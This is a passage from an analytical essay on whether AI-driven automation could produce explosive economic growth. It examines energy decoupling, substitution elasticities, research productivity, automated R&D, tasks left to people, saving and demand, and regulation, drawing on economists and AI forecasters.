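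Better algorithms could also raise the estimate of how many AI workers an energy supply can support. Sharma's C measures the operations a brain performs, which may be far more than its work requires. If an AI needed only a hundredth as many, today's 20 terawatts would support 200 billion workers instead of two billion, without any improvement in chips.

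## Whether economic value can keep growing when energy use does not

A better algorithm gets the same result from less energy. If the whole economy could keep making savings of this kind, a limit on energy would cap its physical size but not its wealth or people's welfare. Economists call it decoupling when output grows faster than energy use. They track it with energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per dollar of GDP. To a close approximation,

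$$\text{GDP growth} = \text{growth in energy use} + \text{rate at which energy intensity falls}$$

An economy with a fixed energy supply can therefore grow only as fast as its energy intensity falls.

### The record since 1990

World GDP rose 49% between 2010 and 2023 while energy supply rose 19%, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*. The International Energy Agency expects GDP to grow about 3% in 2026 while energy demand does not grow, as Portfolio's *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (2026) reports.

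| Period | GDP growth per year | Energy growth per year | Fall in energy intensity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 2010–2023 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 2026 (estimate) | about 3% | about 0 | nearly 3% |

If energy use stayed flat while energy intensity kept falling at its 2010–2023 rate, world GDP could grow 1.7% a year, a little over half its actual growth rate in that period.

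The 2026 figure comes from a crisis, although it looks like the growth without extra energy that optimists hope for. The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil and gas supplies and raised prices. Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* (2026) reports the IEA's warning that part of the improvement comes from households and firms that had to use less, not from better technology. The figure shows that the world economy can get through a year without more energy, but this is weak evidence that it could do so for a century.

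A country can also lower its energy intensity by closing its steel mills and importing steel. The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, cites a study of Switzerland which found that much of the apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. National figures are therefore hard to interpret. Britain's energy use fell by 2.5% a year from 2010 to 2023 while its energy intensity fell by 4% a year, which implies that its economy grew by about 1.5% a year, but these figures leave out the energy used to make its imports. World totals avoid this problem because they include the energy used in every country.

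World totals are instead affected by how statisticians count electricity. A coal plant may burn 2.5 units of fuel for each unit of electricity, while a unit of solar electricity is usually counted as one unit of energy. Replacing the coal plant with solar panels therefore cuts the energy recorded for that electricity by 60%, even if customers use as much electricity as before. The replacement does save fuel, but that saving can happen only once. ESMAP finds that the average efficiency of electricity generation rose by 11% between 2010 and 2023, mainly because renewables supplied a larger share. The efficiency of fossil-fuel plants alone rose by 4%.

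Energy intensity has improved more slowly in industry than in the economy as a whole. Industry's improved by nearly 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 but by only 0.2% a year from 2019 to 2023. That is a bad sign for an automated economy, which would consist largely of industry while growing fast.

### Machines near their maximum efficiency

Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies can't become much more efficient. Electric pumps and motors already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, so perfect ones would save only a tenth of the electricity. The best solar panels convert over 40% of sunlight into electricity, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. Murphy adds that LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but that the theoretical limit for white light is only three times the efficiency of LEDs.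 If efficiency improved by 1% a year, lighting would reach that limit in 110 years.

These ceilings apply to a machine, not to the service people want from it. A gas boiler already turns most of its fuel into heat, yet the IEA estimates that a heat pump in a better-insulated building could cut heating bills by 90%, according to Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026). A firm with efficient pumps can still save energy by fitting wider pipes, which need less pumping power. Computing has much more room for improvement, since each switching event in a chip could use thousands of times less energy before thermal noise became a problem.

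Metal production has limited room to become more energy-efficient. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, so no redesign will make a tonne of steel with a hundredth of today's energy. Economic value could keep growing for centuries without more energy use only if the growth came mostly from people shifting their spending towards services, computation and other things that need little material.

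Murphy also cites research finding that people respond to efficiency gains by using more. New cars, for example, have become about 30% more efficient since 2005, by an estimate in the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), but buyers have moved to larger models, and SUVs made up 48% of sales in 2023. This response is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will reduce total energy use. It matters much less for growth under a fixed energy supply, because people who can't use more energy in total can still use what they save for something else they value.

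### Murphy's shrinking share

Murphy's main argument is that GDP can't keep growing indefinitely once physical resources stop growing, because those resources would have to become almost free. Suppose physical resources stop growing when half the economy depends on them, and GDP keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy thinks such low prices for food, energy and materials are absurd, because people can't live without them and nobody can supply more. One person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

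He concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some point, and that growth then ends. If the share can't go below 25%, for example, the economy can only double after physical growth stops. (He accepts that innovation and other improvements in people's lives could continue.)

The first half of this argument seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a scarce resource can hold its share of spending without stopping growth. Suppose energy and materials account for half of all spending, their supply is fixed, and the output of everything else grows by 2.3% a year. If their relative price also rises by 2.3% a year, they keep their half of spending indefinitely and never become cheap. GDP growth weights each sector's growth by its share of spending, so GDP still grows by half of 2.3%, or 1.15% a year.

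Whether growth does stop depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and everything else. If energy starts with a share a of total costs and its supply is fixed, then in the standard formula with σ below 1, output can never exceed its starting level by more than a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{a}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if the fixed input is 50% of costs | Ceiling if it is 5% of costs |
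|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 160,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, Murphy is right that growth ends, but it ends because the scarce input's share of spending rises towards 100% as everything else becomes plentiful. This is nearly the opposite of the reason he gives.

The first column fits Murphy's assumption that half the economy is physical. Energy alone makes up a much smaller share. ESMAP puts world energy intensity at 3.76 megajoules per dollar of GDP. If all that energy cost as much as crude oil at $80 a barrel, it would come to about 5 cents per dollar, or 8 cents if GDP is converted at market exchange rates instead of adjusted for local prices. This small share is the best argument that output could grow a long way on a fixed energy supply, but only if σ isn't very low. With a σ of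 0.2, fixing an input that makes up just 5% of costs limits output to about twice its starting level.

Nobody knows σ for an economy many times richer than today's. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because "everything else" includes machines, and building machines takes energy. σ could also fall as energy becomes scarcer relative to other inputs.

### What automation would do to energy intensity

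Davidson, who hasn't studied the question in depth, would expect explosive growth to bring large increases in both energy use and energy efficiency. Solar farms could spread over the deserts to supply more energy. Each unit of energy could also produce more value, because AI could deliver services with less energy than human workers need, research could improve existing products, and people could buy new products that use very little energy, such as virtual worlds.

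Most of this is plausible, though replacing workers probably saves less energy than it seems. An accountant who loses a job to an AI still heats a home and eats. Most of the saving comes from the office and the commute, and the AI's electricity offsets some of it. An AI worker that draws 60 watts would offset very little, but one that draws 10 kilowatts would use about four times as much energy as the average person worldwide.

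Energy intensity could also rise before it falls. On Binder's fastest growth path, metals and machinery make up a much larger share of output than today. Such an economy would use much more energy per dollar of output than one that mainly sells services.

GDP per unit of energy seems to have fallen early in the industrial revolution. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *New Perspectives on Growth and Sustainability*, calculate that England and Wales produced about 21 cents of GDP per kilowatt-hour before the industrial revolution and 11 cents in its early stages. In Italy, which industrialised much later, the figure stayed steady. They suggest that AI could cause another such fall, because firms adopt a profitable technology first and worry about its energy use later. One country's experience with steam engines is weak evidence about AI, but the shift towards heavy industry gives a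 separate reason to expect a fall. If so, decoupling would help little during an industrial explosion and matter mainly after physical growth had slowed.

### Several world economies per atom

Over a long enough period, steady growth leads to strange results even if the economy needs no more energy at all. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year for 8,200 years:

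$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

If the economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would have to produce at least three times today's entire world output for every atom it could reach. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get far beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Growing to that size takes 234 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in 234 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20 years.

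Some readers objected that value can grow without more material, because creativity can keep improving what people do with the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible and asks how good life would have to become. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the world's annual output, and a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁸ times today's output. Growth of 2% a year would pass that total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be some 20 billion times better than perfect.

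Vinding considers a cleverer version of the objection, that value may depend on how many ways atoms can be arranged. Even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. He replies that people pay for an actual arrangement, such as a particular song, not for the number of possible arrangements. This is largely right. A huge number of possible songs makes it likelier that a wonderful one exists, but it doesn't make any song worth 10⁷⁰ times as much as the ones people already have.

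Karnofsky's argument assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable about today's output. Measured GDP can grow without this being true, because statisticians compare each year with the one before, at the prices of the time, and multiply the changes together. The resulting index could in principle reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's level without anyone valuing the final year's output 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as much as today's. The calculation is therefore a strong argument that real improvements can't continue at this rate for 10,000 years, but a weaker argument that GDP growth can't.

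Three centuries of 2% growth would make the economy 380 times as large, which is still far below the limit set by the number of atoms. If energy use levelled off in the next century or two, substitution would matter long before that limit did.

### Kardashev's Conundrum

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich argues that energy use hasn't grown exponentially, that civilisations are therefore unlikely ever to use the whole output of a star, and that the power they use is the wrong measure of how advanced they are.

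The statistics don't support the first claim as stated. They are inconsistent with Kardashev's assumption of 1% annual growth, but only because energy use grew faster, at about 2% a year, which would bring a civilisation to Type II sooner. The straight line scores 5.5 points better than the exponential curve on a measure of how well each would predict new data, but the standard error is about 18. Gurovich accepts that this difference doesn't show which model is better, yet later describes growth as "sub-exponential".

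The paper also objects that exponential growth can't produce years in which energy use falls, such as 2009 and 2020. The same objection would apply to a rising straight line, since both describe a trend from which individual years can depart. The paper also says in one place that 2% growth would take about 3,500 years to reach Type II, but its table gives the year 3547, less than 1,600 years after Kardashev wrote.

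Even so, Gurovich is probably right that growth has slowed. On the straight line, world energy use would now grow by about 1.2% a year. Actual growth was 1.3% in 2025 and averaged 1.4% over the previous decade, according to ecomento's *IEA* (2026), which is much closer to the line than to 2%. This is decent evidence about recent decades, but it can't justify extending the line for 1.6 quadrillion years, until energy use matches the Sun's output. An industrial explosion would break the trend within a few years.

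The complaint about power is also fair, since a civilisation that wastes its energy ranks as high on the Kardashev scale as one that uses it well. Gurovich's replacement divides the world's energy use by the number of hashes per second on the Bitcoin network. A hash is the short calculation that Bitcoin miners repeat to earn new coins. A lower number is supposed to mean a more advanced civilisation, which approaches Type II as the energy per hash nears a minimum based on the Landauer limit.

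This measure fell by about 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, while Gurses estimates that the energy used per logic operation has fallen by less than 12 orders of magnitude since 1950. Much of the difference comes from Bitcoin's growth from a hobby into an industry. The measure would double if half of all miners switched off their machines, even though no technology had got worse, and it would improve again if miners wasted more electricity on mining.

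The problem with this ratio is that it divides all the energy people use, including for steel and heating, by the output of one computer network. Gurovich defends the hash rate as the only public record of computation that nobody can forge, but mentions total computing energy and the world's total floating-point operations as alternatives. Dividing total computing energy by total operations would at least measure efficiency, because both figures cover the same machines.

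## Knowledge and research as a limit on growth

An economy with a fixed energy supply can keep growing only if people or AI find better ways to use that energy. Many of the other limits also depend on research, such as designing a solar film that works without caesium or a battery catalyst that lasts more than a few hundred hours.

Making more of the same machines needs no new ideas. A steel mill uses up ore and electricity but not its plans, which a thousand mills can share. Once capable robots exist, Binder's automated economy could double in about a year by copying equipment that engineers already know how to build. Knowledge becomes the binding constraint when faster growth requires better machines, or when an input runs short and nobody has a design that works without it.

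### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe research with this equation:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, or how much the economy can produce from given amounts of labour and equipment, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more progress comes from adding researchers at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

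Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology starts growing at 1.5% a year. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth falls to an eighth of its initial rate by the time technology has doubled. The first doubling takes about 156 years and the second more than 1,200. After a century, technology is 1.8 times its starting level, compared with 4.5 times if ideas had not become harder to find.

Growth stays steady only if research effort keeps increasing. The steady rate is

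$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\,g_S}{\beta}$$

where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. In this example, keeping technology growing at 1.5% a year takes 4.5% more researchers every year, so their number has to double about every 15 years.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in the United States as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity is about 41 times lower.

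| Field | Time for research productivity to halve | β |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 13 years | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 7–11 years | 4.5–7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 11–21 years | 3.7–6.8 |
| New drugs | 20 years | no estimate |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy (second column), but each advance in chips made the next one harder by a much smaller amount (third column). Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity fell this quickly because density grew by about 35% a year, and the small increases in difficulty added up over many doublings.

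In medical research, Bloom and colleagues find that the years of life saved per cancer trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual view that growth has slowed because ideas are getting harder to find. They linked patents to all American firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Firms that patented more continued to grow faster. They attribute the slowdown to other influences on growth, which might include weaker spillovers of knowledge between firms.

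Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent more of what they find. But highly cited and breakthrough patents also became more common relative to research spending, which makes this explanation less likely. Both studies are consistent with each researcher now producing less growth than in the past, but they have different implications for AI. If regulation or weak competition caused part of the decline, the historical β is too high, and AI researchers could achieve more than it implies wherever those obstacles are absent.

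### Constant or accelerating growth

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models in which AI automates production, research or both. In the simplest model of automated production, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, the economy grows at a constant rate, as in Binder's calculation. If A rises, growth accelerates, so the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

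| What AI automates | Conditions | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology stays the same | Constant rate |
| Production | Technology improves steadily | Accelerates |
| Production | Technology improves steadily, and natural resources keep a 5% share of income | Constant, at 20 times the rate of technical progress |
| Research | λ is smaller than β | Faster, but without lasting acceleration |
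| Research | λ is larger than β | Accelerates explosively |
| Research | Extra researchers eventually add nothing | Constant rate |
| Both | No fixed resource holds production back | Accelerates explosively |
| Both | A fixed resource is hard to replace, and λ is smaller than β | Accelerates, then slows |

("Explosively" means that output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. In reality, some limit outside the model would stop it first.)

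When AI automates both production and research, growth accelerates even if ideas get much harder to find. Suppose that factories, laboratories and AI researchers all double every year. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, the steady-rate formula gives

$$g_A = \frac{0.75 \times 0.69}{2.4} \approx 0.22 \text{ per year}$$

Technology would improve by over 20% a year, compared with about 1.25% in the model of ordinary progress. Better technology would then let the factories and laboratories double faster. A higher β weakens this acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

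The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that it would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, because progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough. This condition is demanding because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

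### Learning by building

Manufacturers also improve their products by making them. Davidson and Hadshar used this effect to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They collected figures for how many times production has to double before costs halve, which range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy technologies. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data.

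Their figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from a later version of Bloom and colleagues' work. It is an estimate of β, so it counts doublings of research effort, not of production, and is weak evidence about how much factories improve with each robot they build. The difference would matter less in an automated economy where production and research grew at similar rates.

The experience curves also come from industries run by humans, and a superintelligent AI might learn more from each robot. If it learned ten times as much, it would learn from building one robot what people learn from building ten. On a curve where costs halve after three doublings of cumulative production, this would immediately cut costs by about 54%. Costs would then fall at the same pace with each further doubling.

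AI might also keep learning faster than people, so that costs halved after every two doublings instead of three. After ten doublings, robots would cost a thirty-second of their original price, compared with a tenth on the human curve. One objection is that the AI's advantage per robot would then have to grow without limit as production increased. But people sometimes stop improving a product because they run out of ideas, and a more capable designer could continue. Engineers who understand the physics can also build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed many times first.

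An immediate cost cut and a steeper learning curve would speed up the industrial explosion by a similar amount. In the earlier example, the first doubling took a year, costs halved every three doublings, and the series lasted six years. The immediate cost cut would shorten it to about three years, and the steeper curve to four. A steeper curve seems most plausible for products that theory or simulation can describe well. In a chip plant, where engineers can't predict most defects, even a very capable AI would have to process many wafers.

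### Research when thinking is cheap

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold by the end of the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. With that much AI effort available, research would still need laboratories, materials and time.

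To allow for this, they combine thinking C and physical inputs P into research effort:

$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

If the physical inputs stay fixed, the amount of thinking has to grow 43% faster to sustain the same rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply their requirement by ten to cover such complications, and the result is still far below ten million.

Their formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs (σ) at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5, unlimited thinking with today's laboratories could raise research effort by a factor of only 3.3. If σ were 0.2, the gain would be 35%. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends heavily on how well AI can replace experiments, or how quickly it can build more laboratories.

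AI could replace some physical experiments by reusing old data and running simulations, and it could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each of the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in one year. This is strong evidence that computation can save much laboratory work, but AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. Its predictions also leave out some properties that determine whether a drug works.

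AI research needs few physical materials, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that it needs computing power for experiments and data for training. Trammell and Korinek suggest that useful data may come mainly from observing real economic activity, such as how a factory performs. The supply of such data would then grow only as fast as the economy. This would be a serious constraint if AI automated only research, but a much weaker one if the number of factories were also doubling every year.

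Waiting is harder to avoid, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. A good simulator would let them run more of the tests at once, but someone has to develop it first.

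If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.75, the standard equation implies that a ten-million-fold increase in effort would initially make technology advance about 180,000 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. In that version, the same increase makes progress only 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Both formulas give the same response to a small increase in today's effort, so small increases in the number of human researchers can't show which is right for such a large one.

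Trammell argues that the result depends on how fast researchers improve their methods of working in parallel. If those methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard equation still works. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, growth accelerates later. If they improve even more slowly, growth might rise to a higher rate and stay there.

New copies of an automated researcher can start with the same knowledge and share results immediately, but they may also share blind spots, which would reduce the benefit of running more of them. To measure the effect, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and recording when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

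### Software, mathematics and medicine

AI research in 2026 provides some evidence about how strongly better technology speeds up further research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models.

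In their calculation, the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, and so does the research effort behind it. Tripling efficiency without adding chips would raise a model's score by about seven points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point would have to add about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents became available. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort, which is too little to sustain the acceleration.

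This estimate is very uncertain. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four times in a report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures directly measures research progress.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the present 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises. The calculation is therefore weaker evidence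 that the feedback is still too weak than that it is getting stronger.

Even an acceleration that sustained itself for a while could stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating all the computation in that step would halve the total, and further progress would depend on the other step. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at designing batteries or factories.

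Research in mathematics faces fewer physical obstacles. A computer can check a formal proof, so AI can test an idea without building anything. The same is true of software when automatic tests can show whether a program works. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in such fields and slower progress in particle physics and drug development.

Designing a drug faster with AI doesn't shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for two years. If a drug took ten years to develop and six of those years were trials, doing the rest instantly would still leave six years. Regulatory review can also add delays unrelated to biology. For example, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results.

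Long trials delay new drugs, but they don't necessarily limit how many arrive each year. If AI designed ten times as many promising drugs and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, patients would eventually get about ten times as many treatments, after the same six-year wait. Progress would be much slower if each new drug depended on the results of the previous trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect fixed delays to postpone, but not prevent, a decade with a century's worth of progress.

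Most industrial equipment should take less time to test than drugs do. Engineers can often tell within hours whether a machine tool cuts accurately, although finding out how long it lasts takes longer. Durability is easier to test in a fast-growing economy, which gains little from equipment that lasts for decades. A full outdoor test of a solar film designed to last two months would take two months, compared with 25 years for a conventional panel.

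## Unautomated work, demand, regulation and coordination

Binder calculates growth rates assuming that machines do all the work, the economy reinvests everything it makes, and nobody stops the growth. People could slow growth by keeping some of the work for themselves, consuming more of the output, or restricting AI and robots. Even if they did none of these, someone or something would still have to coordinate a very large number of specialised workers and factories.

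### The tasks that people keep

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as many tasks, each done by people or machines. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and productivity in that task then grows faster because machines improve faster than people do.

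They ask what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. In their accounting,

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{general improvement} + \text{capital's share of income} \times \text{machines' lead over people}$$

From 1950 to 2023, general improvement was about −0.1% a year, capital's share of income averaged 35%, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the actual productivity growth of about 1.2% a year. Without new automation, the tasks that machines already did would have become extremely cheap, and capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. Better machines would then hardly have mattered, because halving the cost of something that makes up a thousandth of spending saves very little. Stopping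 new automation would therefore have removed 87% of productivity growth.

The exact figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The loss is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also had no data on which tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT, which estimated the share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened at half that pace, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the result no longer holds. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all growth and called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

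Computers' share of business income offers better evidence that σ is below 1. It has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, which is what we would expect if computers can't easily replace the other things firms need.

Jones and Tonetti find that if people must always do 5% of an economy's tasks and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises 3.6-fold, by the same formula as for a fixed energy supply. After that, output grows only as fast as people improve. Binder replies that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the last one.

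These answers differ mainly in whether workers move. If a share f of tasks remains and all the freed workers switch to it, the ceiling becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

which is 1/f times the ceiling without any movement.

| Elasticity σ | 5% of tasks left, workers stay put | 5% left, workers move | 25% left, workers stay put | 25% left, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
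| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1,100 | 22,000 | 25 | 100 |

Binder is cautious in using the figure for fixed proportions, but less cautious about the starting point. The columns for workers who move assume that people do every task today. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did only 19% of tasks in 2023, so if all but 5% were automated, each remaining task would get 3.8 times as many workers, not 20 times. Jones and Tonetti's equations then allow output to grow about 8.5-fold.

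Either way, growth could be very fast for a while, but what happens next is harder to predict. An economy that doubles every year grows 20-fold in a little over four years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then, but these would be the tasks that had proved hardest to automate. Four years is also a short time for workers to retrain, for example from accountants to electricians.

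Many of the tasks likely to remain unautomated have nothing to do with making things. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring would hold back construction. A shortage of kindergarten teachers could limit GDP and people's quality of life, but it wouldn't stop steel production from expanding.

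Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* predicts at least 30% growth by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner. In the slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks, so past growth can't show which kind of economy we live in.

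*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that new ideas in this model improve all kinds of work at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose number grows with investment. This omission seems more serious, since transformative AI would provide such workers. But adding them wouldn't settle the dispute with Binder, because they would help only with tasks they could do.

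Economists can estimate σ from past data, but most estimates are for substitution between capital and labour, and they range from about 0.3 to almost 0.9. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower. Nobody can measure the share of tasks that AI will never do until AI has tried them.

### Saving, spending and demand

An economy that reinvests everything leaves its people nothing to eat. In the 1920s, the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a planner should divide output between consumption now and growth later. For an economy that could grow at g_max if it saved everything, the best growth rate is

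$$g = \frac{g_{\max} - \delta}{\eta}$$

Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth half as much to them if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Binder's rates after all adjustments are 0.59 per year with emergency running and 0.95 with no stops. The table applies the Ramsey rule to both, with impatience of 2% a year.

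| η | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time, emergency running | Doubling time, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 97% | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| 1.5 | about 65% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | about 48% | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |

Estimates of η mostly fall between 1 and 2. Binder's example gives doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years, which correspond to an η of about 1.5 and impatience of about 10% a year. Impatience that high would make sense if people thought a catastrophe might destroy their savings.

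On this theory, saving is therefore a fairly mild constraint on growth. Even if people reinvested only a fifth of what remained after replacing worn-out equipment, the emergency rate would fall to about 0.12 and the economy would double in six years, several times faster than any rich country grows now. The weak point is η, because economists estimate it from people whose incomes change modestly, and it may be quite different for people whose consumption doubles every two years.

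The Ramsey rule also assumes a single planner, but Binder expects competition to push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce 2.2 times as much as the second after two years.

One commenter on his series asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Part of the answer is that in a fast-growing economy the main customers are other factories, as when a new steel mill buys machine tools from a company that buys steel. But unless someone wants growth for its own sake, investment is worthwhile only if it eventually leads to something people want. Another commenter suggested that demand could come from arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology, which have no natural limit. The first reasonably replied that these are rather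 particular futures, not just the normal economy sped up.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If output doubled every 20 months, it would grow tenfold in five and a half years. Demand therefore seems to limit the economy's eventual size more than its growth rate, but an economy growing this fast could reach that limit within a decade.

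This assumes that people can afford the goods. If robots replace workers, wages may fall while output rises. The income from that output goes to whoever owns the machines, and growth continues as long as the owners spend or reinvest it. If they did neither, factories would stand idle even if many people needed their products. How output is shared could therefore affect growth as well as fairness.

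People may also prefer some things to come from other people. Audiences still watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference covers 5 to 10% of today's tasks and that σ is about 0.7 in what people consume, so output could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That estimate is generous, and with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, a 10% share would limit growth to about 27-fold. But the limit would apply only to the value of what people consume, so energy use, chip production or military strength could grow far more.

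National accounts measure how much people save today. They can't tell us how much people would want of goods that nobody has yet made.

### Regulation and deliberate restraint

Governments could forbid rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this among nine arguments against "explosive" growth, which they define as world output rising within a year to at least 30% above its previous peak. They roughly estimate the probability that each obstacle would prevent such growth, assuming AI can do most human work.

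| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Inputs that are hard to expand, such as land and energy | 10–33% |
| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | 10–33% |
| AI that is hard to control or rely on | 10–33% |
| Growth that official statistics fail to record | 10–33% |
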